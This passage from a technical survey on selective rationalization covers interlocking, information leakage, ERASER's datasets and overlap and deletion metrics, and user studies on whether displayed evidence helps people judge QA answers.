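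A2R addresses interlocking by adding a second predictor during training. It reads the whole text, with each sentence weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it always has some access to sentence 1. The selector learns from this second predictor, and an added loss term penalises disagreement between it and the original predictor, which reads only the selected sentences. Only the original predictor is used at test time. With the 80% mark, A2R selected the first sentence in 29.8% of reviews and reached an overlap of 53.2. On unaltered reviews, it raised overlap from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. Overlap barely changed for appearance, where interlocking had not been a problem.

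A2R failed in one test. The researchers first trained the predictor only on first sentences for 20 passes through the data, then trained the whole system on palate ratings. It selected the first sentence in 97% of reviews. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) accordingly notes that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that earlier remedies in general only reduce the problem. They train the two modules separately, using a genetic search, which tries many candidates and builds new ones from the best. FRESH avoids interlocking more simply, because its selector never responds to the predictor. The selector can still choose poorly, but the predictor does not reinforce that choice.

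### Unselected text that leaks in

All of this assumes that the predictor receives only the selected sentences, which depends on how the system is implemented. Language models such as BERT turn each word into a vector, and every layer updates the vector using the other words in the input. By the last layer, the vectors for "Maren grew up in Bergen" can contain the information that Maren designed the hall, even though that fact comes from another sentence. If a system reads the whole document and then keeps only the vectors of the selected sentences, those vectors can still contain information from the rest of the document, and in the worst case the vector for the seating sentence could contain "Bergen".

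Paranjape and colleagues leave some doubt about whether content from unselected sentences can reach their predictor. They define the rationale as the selected sentences' vectors, which their selector computes from the full text. If the predictor received these vectors, content would leak. But they also state that they apply the mask in every layer and attention head of the predictor (attention heads are the components that move information between words). If the predictor starts again from the original words, this prevents leakage at test time. The mask has to cover every layer because a selected word that picked up content from an unselected one in the first layer would carry it through all the others.

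Han and colleagues' model does not have this protection, because it scores possible answer words using vectors computed from the full documents.

Zhao and colleagues' HUG avoids the problem by giving the selected sentences to a separate model as plain text. Glockner and colleagues' model goes further by reading each sentence separately, with only the question, even while selecting. This also prevents the signalling described above. The model can't learn the answer from one sentence and then favour another as a code for it, because each sentence's score depends only on that sentence and the question.

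The drawback is that each sentence has to be useful on its own. Glockner and colleagues also tried pairs of sentences. They still encoded each sentence separately, then merged the two vectors by keeping the larger value at each position. On MultiRC, this raised rationale F1 from 21.4 to 27.5 without training on gold rationales. But the model never encodes the two sentences together, so it can link "Maren" in one to "Maren" in the other only if the merged vector preserves that connection.

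Leakage is easy to test for. A developer can fix the selection, replace the unselected sentences with unrelated text of the same length, and run the predictor again. If nothing leaks, the predictor's output probabilities should not change beyond rounding.

### A predictor that already knows the answer

A predictor may also receive the right sentences and not need them. One MultiRC question asks what the judge told Mr. Thorndike about the law, and most people would answer it correctly without reading the story. The correct options include that the law is not vindictive and that wealth cannot sway it, and the wrong ones include that it is unjust.

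Such questions also give a latent selector nothing to learn from, since the predictor does equally well with any selection. Zhao and colleagues saw a possible effect of this when they compared a version of HUG that used BART, which writes out the answer, with one that used RoBERTa, which only classifies it.

| Answer model | FEVER sentence F1 | MultiRC sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART, writes the answer | 81.5 | 48.4 |
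| RoBERTa, classifies the answer | 82.0 | 20.0 |

The choice made little difference on FEVER, where a claim is hard to verify without the article. On MultiRC, it changed sentence F1 by 28 points. (The paper's text gives the gap as over 32, which doesn't match its table.) Zhao and colleagues suggest that BART makes better use of the labels because it must assign a high probability to every word of the answer.

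That is plausible, but some of the 28 points may reflect the selector learning to match wording rather than to find evidence for the verdict. For MultiRC, BART has to write out all the answer options and whether each is correct. A sentence that shares wording with the options makes them easier to write, even if common sense already settles which are true.

The larger version of HUG scored 55.6 on MultiRC sentences, with no sign that its greater knowledge made it select worse. However, its selector was also larger, which may have outweighed any harm from a more knowledgeable answer model.

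Asking the predictor the question without any text is the natural way to check whether it needs the selected sentences. Glockner and colleagues' model does this when selecting sentences, but it may still show a sentence that only makes it slightly more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. Directly comparing the predictor's answers with and without the sentence is more informative.

### Why these sentences?

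Even without these faults, a rationale doesn't show why the selector chose it, which matters when someone wants to dispute an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder from which a model selects only the word "nice" before predicting "positive". The word supports the prediction, but something must have led the selector to leave out the complaints about price and loose clamps, and the rationale doesn't show what it was.

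Zheng and colleagues tested how well people can understand a selector from its behaviour. They trained two models to rate the sentiment of single sentences, one using Lei and colleagues' random sampling and the other using a continuous approximation. They then replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "piece" with "slice". Human raters checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the same rationale would still be adequate in all 91. When a replacement left the model's prediction unchanged, the selected words still changed in 22.6% of cases for the sampling model and 33.5% for the continuous model, which was more accurate. In the continuous model, over 70% of the changes were to words other than the one replaced.

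The researchers also showed graduate students with machine learning experience ten of a model's decisions, then asked them to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. The study is small, and selections of whole sentences may be more stable than selections of words. Some of the instability may also be harmless, since a selector could switch between two equally good words for trivial reasons. But if people with relevant training can't anticipate such small changes, a lay reader is unlikely to infer the selector's reasons from a single rationale.

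A simple selection rule would solve this. With Yadav and colleagues' untrained formula, anyone can work out why one set of sentences scored higher than another. The explanation would mostly concern shared words, which is less than a reader might hope for, but it would accurately describe how the sentences were selected.

### What a reader may infer

Suppose a system answers Bergen and displays the two Maren sentences. What a reader may conclude depends on which safeguards the developers used.

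| Safeguard | What the reader may infer | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor reads only the selected words, with no vectors from the full text | No other sentence reached the predictor directly | The choice of sentences signalled the answer |
| The developers trained the selector and predictor separately | The two did not develop a code or lock each other into a poor choice | The selection still reflects an answer the selector had reached |
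| A second predictor can't answer from the unselected text | The rationale has not left out usable evidence | The rationale contains a cue as well as evidence |
| The selector scores each sentence without reading the others | The choice of one sentence doesn't pass on what another contains | The sentence matches the question's words without supporting the answer |
| The predictor gives a different answer without any text | The selection made a difference to the answer | Only one of the two sentences mattered |
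| A simple published rule selects the sentences | The reader can find out why the system chose them | The predictor used them in an unexpected way |

None of these safeguards shows how the predictor combined the sentences. Testing whether it used the link through Maren requires changing the sentences, for example by naming a different architect in the first one and leaving "Maren grew up in Bergen" as it is. A predictor that follows the chain would then have no grounds for answering Bergen, while one that outputs the only city it can find would still answer Bergen.

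## How is agreement with human rationales scored, and what does it tell a reader?

Researchers more often compare a system's rationales with those that people marked than edit sentences to see how a predictor's output changes. Editing takes a new experiment for every question, while the comparison takes only an annotated dataset and a formula, both of which ERASER was meant to standardise. The comparison measures plausibility, so it can't show what the system relied on, but it could still indicate whether the rationales are useful for checking answers.

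### ERASER's seven datasets

HotpotQA is not in ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues adapted seven other datasets with very different text lengths.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Share of text marked as gold | Exhaustive annotation | Human agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | What a medical trial found about a treatment | 4,761 | 1.3% | For some articles | Not measured |
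| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | 6.6% | For 199 test articles | 0.618 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative verdict | 774 | 9.4% | For all test reviews | 0.712 |
| FEVER | Fact checking against a Wikipedia article | 327 | 20.0% | More or less, by default | 0.854 |
| MultiRC | Multiple-choice questions about short passages | 303 | 17.4% | More or less, by default | 0.728 |
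| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common sense questions | 28 | 26.6% | More or less, by default | 0.619 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 27.3% | More or less, by default | 0.743 |

Exhaustive annotation, which marks all the evidence for an answer instead of just enough to justify it, is expensive. The medical professionals who annotated Evidence Inference took 31 minutes per article, at an average cost of $13, so each article got only one annotator and there is no figure for agreement between annotators.

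The original FEVER task requires a system to search Wikipedia and allows the verdict "not enough info". ERASER removed that verdict and every claim whose evidence lay in more than one article. Those multi-article claims were the ones most like HotpotQA's bridge questions. In ERASER's version, the system gets one article of about twelve sentences.

MultiRC is the closest of the seven datasets to multi-hop question answering because its questions are designed to depend on several sentences, though all from one passage. The team turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false item. All the options for a question, including the false ones, share one gold rationale.

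BoolQ's creators had not kept the versions of the Wikipedia articles they used, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the paragraph that best matched each original passage. They dropped the question if the match was poor. A gold rationale in BoolQ is therefore a paragraph, averaging 110 tokens, in an article of about 175 sentences.

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

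$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two people each marked a random fifth of the tokens, they would agree on $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 68\%$ of them, and kappa would be zero. With that much chance agreement, FEVER's 0.854 would correspond to agreement on about 95% of tokens.

Measured by F1, people's agreement with the reference rationales was 87 out of 100 on FEVER, 75 on MultiRC and 62 on BoolQ. These figures give a rough idea of how high a system could score, but they are less reliable than their original three decimal places suggest. The FEVER figure comes from 24 documents. The BoolQ figure comes from comparing each of three annotators with the majority vote, which included that annotator's own vote and so favours agreement.

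### Counting the overlap

ERASER has two measures for systems that select definite pieces of text. Token F1, which appeared in earlier comparisons, combines precision (the share of selected tokens that are gold) with recall (the share of gold tokens that the system selected). IOU F1 works on continuous stretches of text. For a predicted stretch $P$ and a gold stretch $G$, intersection over union is

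$$\mathrm{IOU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}.$$

A predicted stretch counts as a match if its intersection over union (IOU) with some gold stretch is above 0.5, and the F1 score is computed from these matches.

Suppose the gold rationale is one stretch of 20 tokens, and the system selects a stretch of 30 tokens that shares 15 with it. The union has $20 + 30 - 15 = 35$ tokens, so the IOU is $15/35 = 0.43$. That is no match, and IOU F1 is zero. Token precision is $15/30 = 0.5$, recall is $15/20 = 0.75$, and token F1 is

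$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 + 0.75} = 0.60.$$

If the system dropped six of the tokens that aren't in the human rationale, the IOU would rise to $15/29 = 0.52$. IOU F1 would rise from 0 to 1, but token F1 would rise only to 0.68. For a single pair of stretches, IOU F1 gives full credit above an IOU of 0.5 and none below it. Token F1 for the pair equals $2\,\mathrm{IOU}/(1 + \mathrm{IOU})$, so that threshold corresponds to a token F1 of two thirds.

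The jump also appears in real results. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ERASER's measures, which are still standard, to score hate speech classifiers in *Disagreeing Rationales*. They trained one model twice, first on the words that most annotators had marked and then on the words that at least one annotator had marked. Token F1 rose from 50 to 53, while IOU F1 rose from 14 to 50. A reader who saw only the IOU F1 scores would overestimate how much the rationales had changed.

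For systems that score every token without selecting any, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It ranks the tokens by score, moves a cut-off down the ranking, and records precision and recall at each point. If a text has two gold tokens and the system ranks them first and third, precision is 1 at the first gold token and 2/3 at the second. The area, as usually computed, is the average of the two, 0.83. A random ranking's score roughly equals the share of tokens that are gold.

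By this measure, attention weights agreed with human rationales much better than random scores did on BoolQ (0.525 against 0.074), but no better on FEVER (0.235 against 0.244). The BoolQ model used fixed word vectors, while the FEVER model used BERT, whose vectors mix information between words. This mixing may be why the FEVER model's attention weights didn't match the words people marked.

### What the first systems scored

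For select-then-predict models, DeYoung and colleagues scored only the answers and the agreement with human rationales, because they regarded such models as faithful by construction. In their strongest pipeline, BERT-to-BERT, one BERT model trained on human rationales picks a sentence, and a second answers from it. They compared this pipeline with their own reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' method, trained with and without human rationales. All scores are out of 100.

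| Dataset | Model | Answer | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BERT-to-BERT | 87.7 | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| FEVER | Lei and colleagues, with gold rationales | 71.9 | 21.8 | 23.4 |
| FEVER | Lei and colleagues, answers only | 71.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MultiRC | BERT-to-BERT | 63.3 | 41.6 | 41.2 |
| MultiRC | Lei and colleagues, with gold rationales | 65.5 | 27.1 | 45.6 |
| MultiRC | Lei and colleagues, answers only | 64.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
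| BoolQ | BERT-to-BERT | 54.4 | 5.2 | 13.4 |
| BoolQ | Lei and colleagues, with gold rationales | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The pipeline's lead on FEVER is partly an artefact of the experimental setup. The team could not run Lei and colleagues' method with BERT on the larger datasets, so they ran it with older word vectors on FEVER and BoolQ.

On MultiRC, where both systems used BERT, BERT-to-BERT is well ahead on IOU F1, but Lei and colleagues' method is ahead on token F1. A method that selects single tokens can pick many of the right words without reproducing any human-marked span closely enough to count as a match.

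The BoolQ scores would be poor even if the pipeline had picked well. An average BoolQ sentence has about 20 tokens. If the pipeline picked one such sentence from the gold paragraph of 110 tokens, the IOU would be $20/110 = 0.18$, too low to count as a match, and token F1 would be 31 out of 100. A reader might well find that sentence a better rationale than the whole paragraph.

### Scoring the answer and the rationale together

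A system can answer one question correctly with a bad rationale and the next wrongly with a good one, and separate averages will hide it. Yang and colleagues therefore gave HotpotQA a joint score. They first compute precision and recall over supporting sentences, and over the words of the answer, and then multiply:

$$\text{joint precision} = P_{\text{ans}} \times P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad \text{joint recall} = R_{\text{ans}} \times R_{\text{sup}}.$$

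Joint F1 combines these two products in the same way that token F1 combines ordinary precision and recall.

In the Beecham question, for example, the gold sentences are 1, 2, 4 and 6. A system selects sentences 2, 6 and 7 and answers "March 19", without the year. Two of its three sentences are gold, and it found two of the four gold sentences, so $P_{\text{sup}} = 2/3$ and $R_{\text{sup}} = 1/2$. Its answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Joint precision is therefore 2/3 and joint recall is 1/3, which gives a joint F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the answer alone and 0.57 for the sentences alone.

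Yang and colleagues' baseline scored 59.0 on answers, 66.6 on supporting facts and 41.4 jointly. To measure human performance, they had at least three more workers annotate each of 1,000 questions, and scored the original worker against the best-matching new annotation. Human joint F1 was 82.6, but the answer and the set of sentences both matched exactly on only 52.3% of questions, so a system's failure to reproduce the gold set exactly may not be an error.

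Glockner and colleagues used a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if the answer is right and the system selected every sentence of a gold rationale. On FEVER, their best models met this standard for 83.9% of claims. On MultiRC, the highest score was 7.1%, from a model that could select up to two sentences and was trained on gold rationales. That model answered 67.7% of items correctly. Models that could select only one sentence scored zero because every MultiRC rationale has at least two.

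The model gave a correct answer with the complete annotated rationale on only 7.1% of MultiRC items, so someone using it would almost never see all the annotated evidence next to a correct answer. Glockner and colleagues conclude that, if the annotations are exhaustive, the other 92.9% are not classified correctly for the right reasons. That conclusion is too strong, because about 28% of the training items have gold rationales of three or more sentences, which the model could never return, and it chose a second sentence only about half the time. When they gave credit for any shared gold sentence, the figure rose from 7.1% to 55.7%.

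### Good rationales that score badly

All these scores assume that the gold rationale is the right one, and there are several ways for that to fail.

A text may support an answer in two separate places, as the Joan Crawford article does with its two sentences about her marriages. If an evaluator combined both sentences into one gold rationale, a system that picked one would have a recall of one half and an F1 of 0.67, while a system that picked both would get a perfect score even though the second sentence is redundant. Glockner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each selection with the single most similar gold rationale, but this method only works if the annotators recorded both alternatives.

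Annotators often didn't mark all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues class FEVER as more or less exhaustive, while Glockner and colleagues state that it is not, and the dataset's own quality check supports Glockner and colleagues. *FEVER* (2018) reports that, for 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Compared with the experts' annotations, the ordinary ones had a precision of 95.4% and a recall of 72.4%, so they missed more than a quarter of the usable evidence. The gap should be smaller in ERASER's version, where the system sees only one article, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

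Systems have found some of the evidence that annotators missed. After the competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), volunteers reviewed a sample of the evidence submitted for claims on which at least one system had been marked wrong. For claims already labelled as supported or refuted, they identified 308 new sets of valid evidence that the scoring had treated as errors. Of these sets, 280 were single sentences.

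ERASER's exhaustive annotations show roughly how large the effect is. In film reviews, the original annotators marked 7.5% of the validation text, while exhaustive annotators marked 19.1%. The comparison is rough because the exhaustive annotators covered only 50 of the reviews. Suppose the original marks are a subset of the exhaustive ones. A system that selected exactly the exhaustive set, and so gave a perfect rationale, would have a precision of only $7.5/19.1 = 39\%$ and a token F1 of 56 when scored against the original marks.

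Agreement with human rationales is also hard to interpret for false answer options in MultiRC, because the passage may contain nothing that disproves them. One question asks what Mary was doing when Max saw a squirrel, and one option is "reading". Two of Glockner and colleagues' models correctly rejected it. The model trained on gold rationales selected the sentence in which Max sees the squirrel, while the label-only model selected one about Max and Mary's adventures together. Neither sentence proves that Mary wasn't reading, and probably nothing else in the passage does. When their best label-only model rejected a false option, the sentence it selected was gold 36% of the time, compared with 79% when it accepted a true one. Training with gold rationales raised the 36% to 80% but hardly improved the answers. The model had learned which sentence annotators associate with the question, which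 is a fairly arbitrary skill when the correct response is that nothing in the passage supports the option.

Annotators also differ about how much evidence to mark. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which extended FEVER to whole Wikipedia pages with tables, found that for 27% of claims one annotator's evidence was a proper subset of another's. When two annotators chose identical evidence, their agreement on the verdict was very high (0.92), so most of their disagreements about verdicts came from choosing different evidence.

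Annotators disagree more on subjective tasks. In the English and Portuguese hate speech datasets that Muscato and colleagues used, agreement on which words to mark was 0.49 and 0.62 by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Two people may agree that a message is hateful but highlight different words. Researchers usually keep only the words that a majority marked, so the gold rationale doesn't show this disagreement. Factual questions leave less room for it, though HotpotQA's workers also agreed less about the supporting sentences than about the answers.

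### Does a better score make a rationale more useful?

Schuff and colleagues begin with a system that answers a HotpotQA question correctly and displays two sentences as evidence. One sentence is gold and the other is irrelevant, and the gold sentence that contains the answer is missing. The joint F1 is 0.5, but a user cannot check the answer from the evidence shown.

They proposed two scores that need no gold rationales. LocA measures whether the answer appears in the displayed sentences:

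$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O},$$

where $A$ is the number of answers, $I$ the number found inside the rationale and $O$ the number found in other sentences. If 80 of 100 answers are inside and 20 outside, LocA is $80/120 = 0.67$. The other score, FARM, is a deletion test that rewards a system if its answers change when displayed sentences disappear and stay the same when other sentences do.

They also made two modified versions of an existing HotpotQA system. One, called Select and Forget, blanks out the vectors of unselected sentences before answering. The other is trained with an added penalty unless the answer and the rationale are both correct.

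Forty people judged answers to 25 HotpotQA questions. Each person saw either one system's output or the gold answers and rationales, and decided whether each answer was correct. The researchers excluded questions that a participant already knew the answer to and responses that were suspiciously fast or slow.

| Measure | Original system | Select and Forget | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting-fact F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
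| Supporting-fact recall | 85.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| FARM, removing up to four sentences | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| Correct judgements, change from original | – | +9.2% | +10.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted, change from original | – | −9.3% | −6.4% |
| Overestimate of the system's accuracy | 2.9% | −6.4% | 0.9% |

Joint F1, which HotpotQA uses to rank systems, ranked the three systems in the reverse order of how well people could judge them. The system with the extra penalty had the worst overlap with gold rationales, yet its users were the best informed. It selected more sentences than the others, so its precision was low (66.8%, against 78.0% for the original) and its recall high. F1 treats unnecessary and missing sentences alike, but for a person checking an answer, an unnecessary sentence adds a few seconds of reading, while a missing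 one can make the check impossible.

The study is good evidence that a higher joint F1 need not help users, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this. The evidence for the new scores is much weaker. People accepted wrong answers less often from systems that scored higher on FARM and LocA, as one would hope. But three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so any score has a one in three chance of matching or exactly reversing the ranking on a given human measure by chance, and the researchers compared about twenty scores with ten human measures. The study also had only about ten people per system.

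A larger study, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), tested the more basic question of whether evidence helps people catch errors at all. It recruited 75 people for each of seven conditions. Each person saw or heard answers to 40 questions typed into Google and accepted or rejected each answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The evidence came from the Wikipedia passage where the system had found its answer.

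| What participants received | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, spoken | 57.2% | – |
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1% | 40% |
| The same with an evidence sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 34% |
| The same with an evidence sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 32% |
| The same with a whole passage, spoken | 70.4% | – |
| The same with a whole passage, on screen | 77.6% | 30% |

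Confidence here is the system's estimate of its chance of being right, adjusted to match its actual success rate. Evidence clearly worked better than confidence, though the study design slightly favored evidence because the researchers had removed questions where the answer was correct but the evidence didn't justify it. People still accepted about a third of the wrong answers when shown the evidence.

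Most of these mistakes (60 to 65%) came from evidence that only sounded right. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and gave a sentence about his birth name and religious order as evidence. The sentence doesn't mention adoption, but many people accepted the answer. LocA would not have flagged this error, because the sentence contains the answer.

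Another 30 to 35% came from shared wording. In one example, the system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams, and its evidence was a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each. That sentence contains the correct answer, 15, so an annotator could have marked it as gold. A system can therefore match the gold rationale exactly, give the wrong answer, and still persuade people.

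Participants' opinions did not reliably reflect any of this. At least 80% found the information helpful in every condition that included confidence or evidence, and half did when shown only the answer.

Other studies find mixed effects on catching errors:

- *QED* (2020) tested highlights that connect phrases in the question with phrases in the passage. González and colleagues describe the resulting gains as marginal.
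- In *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* (2022), 500 people judged whether a system had counted something correctly. Every type of explanation helped, most of all when the count was wrong.
- *HoT* (2025) had language models highlight the facts from the question that they used in their reasoning. People recognised correct answers more often with highlights (84.5% against 78.8%) but caught wrong ones less often, with an accuracy of only 54.8%.

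The difference may be whether the explanation gives people something to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of AI answers about documents, people who saw retrieved passages judged the answers about as well as those given the full document, and faster. People who instead saw a language model's explanation of whether the answer was supported were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and some used them to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

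### Asking an expert directly

Overlap scores are a proxy for a person's judgement of a rationale, which can also be collected directly. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had a lawyer judge the rationales. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They then extracted rationales from it with MaRC, the mask search by Brinner and Zarrieß, and with ISR, which tries several ways of scoring words and keeps whichever works best for each text.

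The study used ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. One legal expert read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported the finding. A second expert then saw only the text selected by the first expert or by one of the methods, and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that there was one.

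ISR's rationales failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Yet MaRC had the best deletion scores of all the methods tested, so the text it selected did affect the classifier's predictions. Many of its selections were fragments such as "stated that, based", or parts of dates and paragraph numbers. The human expert marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. The expert selected 91 passages, compared with MaRC's 168, and about a quarter less text overall.

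The study was small, with one lawyer judging ten cases. Some of the failure also comes from the choice of unit, since ISR could select stretches as short as five tokens. Selecting whole sentences would have avoided fragments, but might still have returned the wrong sentences. A rationale that looks bad may also accurately show that the classifier relies on fragments, in which case the lawyer's verdict is a reason to distrust the classifier. The classifier's respectable F1 of 0.77 on predicting violations did not reveal the problem.

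Expert time was the main resource the evaluation needed, so the researchers also tried replacing the second expert with language models. The highest agreement was a kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), from Llama 3.1 70B judging whether a rationale was sufficient. Gemma 2, given no examples, did no better than chance on the same task. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. With 30 sets of rationales, the intervals would be wide for any model.

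## How does ERASER measure faithfulness?

In the legal study, MaRC had the best deletion scores, although the lawyer rejected most of its rationales. A deletion test removes part of the input and measures how the model's output changes, regardless of what people think of the text. ERASER has two such scores. DeYoung and colleagues based them on Zaidan and colleagues' edited film reviews and on Yu and colleagues' check of the unselected text.

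### Two deletion scores

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ assigns to its predicted answer $j$ given the full text $x$. The rationale is $r$, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without it.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a claim being supported. The probability falls to 0.35 when the rationale is removed and to 0.80 when only the rationale is kept. Comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.35 = 0.55$, and sufficiency is $0.90 - 0.80 = 0.10$.

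Both results are good, because ERASER rewards high comprehensiveness scores and low sufficiency scores. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a higher score means a less sufficient rationale. A sufficiency score of 0.60 here would mean that the model's probability was only 0.30 when it was given the rationale alone.

Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident when the rationale was removed, which would be odd if the rationale were the reason for the answer. A negative sufficiency score means the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. This could happen with a mixed film review if the rationale contained only the praise. ERASER treats lower sufficiency scores as better, even below zero, so it would rate this rationale above one that reproduced the model's original confidence exactly. The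 software library ferret, which computes the same scores, lists zero as the best sufficiency value, which seems more sensible.

The answer $j$ is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, and the calculation does not use gold rationales. The Renn sentence scored zero on overlap when the word-matching system answered Oslo, but it would get a high comprehensiveness score because deleting it would make Oslo much less probable.

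### Turning importance scores into rationales

Many explanation methods give every token an importance score instead of selecting text. ERASER turns these scores into a rationale by keeping the $k_d$ highest-scoring tokens, where $k_d$ is the average length of the human rationales in dataset $d$. On MultiRC, that is roughly 50 tokens out of 300. This cut-off is convenient but arbitrary, since a model may rely on much more or much less text than people mark.

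ERASER therefore also has an averaged version, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It borrows the idea from image classification, where researchers removed regions of a picture in order of importance. ERASER deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the falls in probability:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\big(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\big).$$

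Here $|\mathcal{B}| = 5$ is the number of deletion levels, not counting level 0, which deletes nothing, and $r_k$ is the text deleted at level $k$. If the five falls are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.53, they add up to 1.20. Level 0 adds a fall of zero but counts as a sixth term, so the score is $1.20/6 = 0.20$.

The two largest deletions account for 0.88 of the 1.20, so the average depends mostly on how far the probability falls when a fifth or half of the text is deleted. If the probability on the full text is 0.90, the highest possible average is $5 \times 0.90/6 = 0.75$, reached when the probability falls to zero at every deletion level.

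DeYoung and colleagues define averaged sufficiency in the same way. Taken literally, this definition has an extra term that is the drop in the predicted probability when the model gets none of the text, and that drop can be large.

Two papers can also report different scores for the same model and explanation because their implementations differ. ferret leaves out the undeleted term, so it would give the example above a score of $1.20/5 = 0.24$. If two levels pick the same tokens, it counts that selection only once. This matters for short texts such as those in e-SNLI, where 1% and 5% of 16 tokens are both less than one token. ferret can also replace tokens with a mask symbol instead of deleting them.

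### What the first scores showed

DeYoung and colleagues trained one model per dataset and scored the input tokens using attention weights, gradients and LIME. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. The random scores in the table are averages over ten runs. AUPRC measures how highly a method ranks the tokens that people marked.

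| Dataset | Method | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| MultiRC | Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| MultiRC | Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| FEVER | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| FEVER | Gradients | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
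| FEVER | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| FEVER | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On MultiRC, attention scores matched human rationales best, but deleting the tokens with the highest scores affected the model only slightly more than deleting random ones (comprehensiveness of 0.036 against 0.029). LIME matched human rationales less well, but its comprehensiveness was six times as high as attention's. Choosing a method by its agreement with human rationales would therefore have favored attention, which revealed little about what the model's answers depended on.

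Plausible explanations are not necessarily less faithful. On FEVER, LIME scored best on all three measures, while attention did about as well as chance. The deletion scores somewhat favor LIME, because it builds its own scores in a similar way, by altering the text and observing the output.

On BoolQ, attention scores matched human rationales far better than random scores did, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.010. But the BoolQ model performed poorly, with an answer F1 of 47, and all three methods had a comprehensiveness below 0.03. DeYoung and colleagues noticed that deletion scores differ little between methods when the model performs badly.

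These scores need to be compared with the random rows. On e-SNLI, the best sufficiency score was LIME's 0.389, far worse than the 0.081 that random selection got on MultiRC. But keeping a tenth of a 16-token text leaves only a word or two, which are unlikely to show whether one sentence follows from another, however they are chosen. LIME's score therefore doesn't show that it explains the e-SNLI model badly. Attention did worse than random selection on e-SNLI (0.583 against 0.487).

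### Models that received no deletion scores

ERASER reports deletion scores only for methods that score tokens, because DeYoung and colleagues counted select-then-predict models as faithful by construction. They note in a footnote that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. In their version of Lei and colleagues' method, the two are separate networks but train together, so it is unclear whether they count as independent. Joint training can let the selector learn to signal the answer through which tokens it selects, regardless of what those tokens mean.

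A sufficiency score would be pointless for a model whose predictor answers from the rationale alone. Removing the rest of the text would not change its output, so every rationale would score zero.

Comprehensiveness is different. A developer could give the predictor the unselected sentences of the concert hall text instead of the two Maren sentences. If it still answered Bergen with the same confidence, it either remembered the answer or found it in the Renn sentence, and in both cases it didn't need the rationale. By exempting these models, ERASER left out a number that could have exposed a predictor that already knew the answer. (The number would need careful reading, because a predictor trained only on selected sentences may respond unpredictably to leftovers.)

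### When either of two sentences would do

Glockner and colleagues give the example of an article on Joan Crawford in which either of two consecutive sentences is enough to support the claim that she had four marriages. The first states that she married four times, and the second states that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death.

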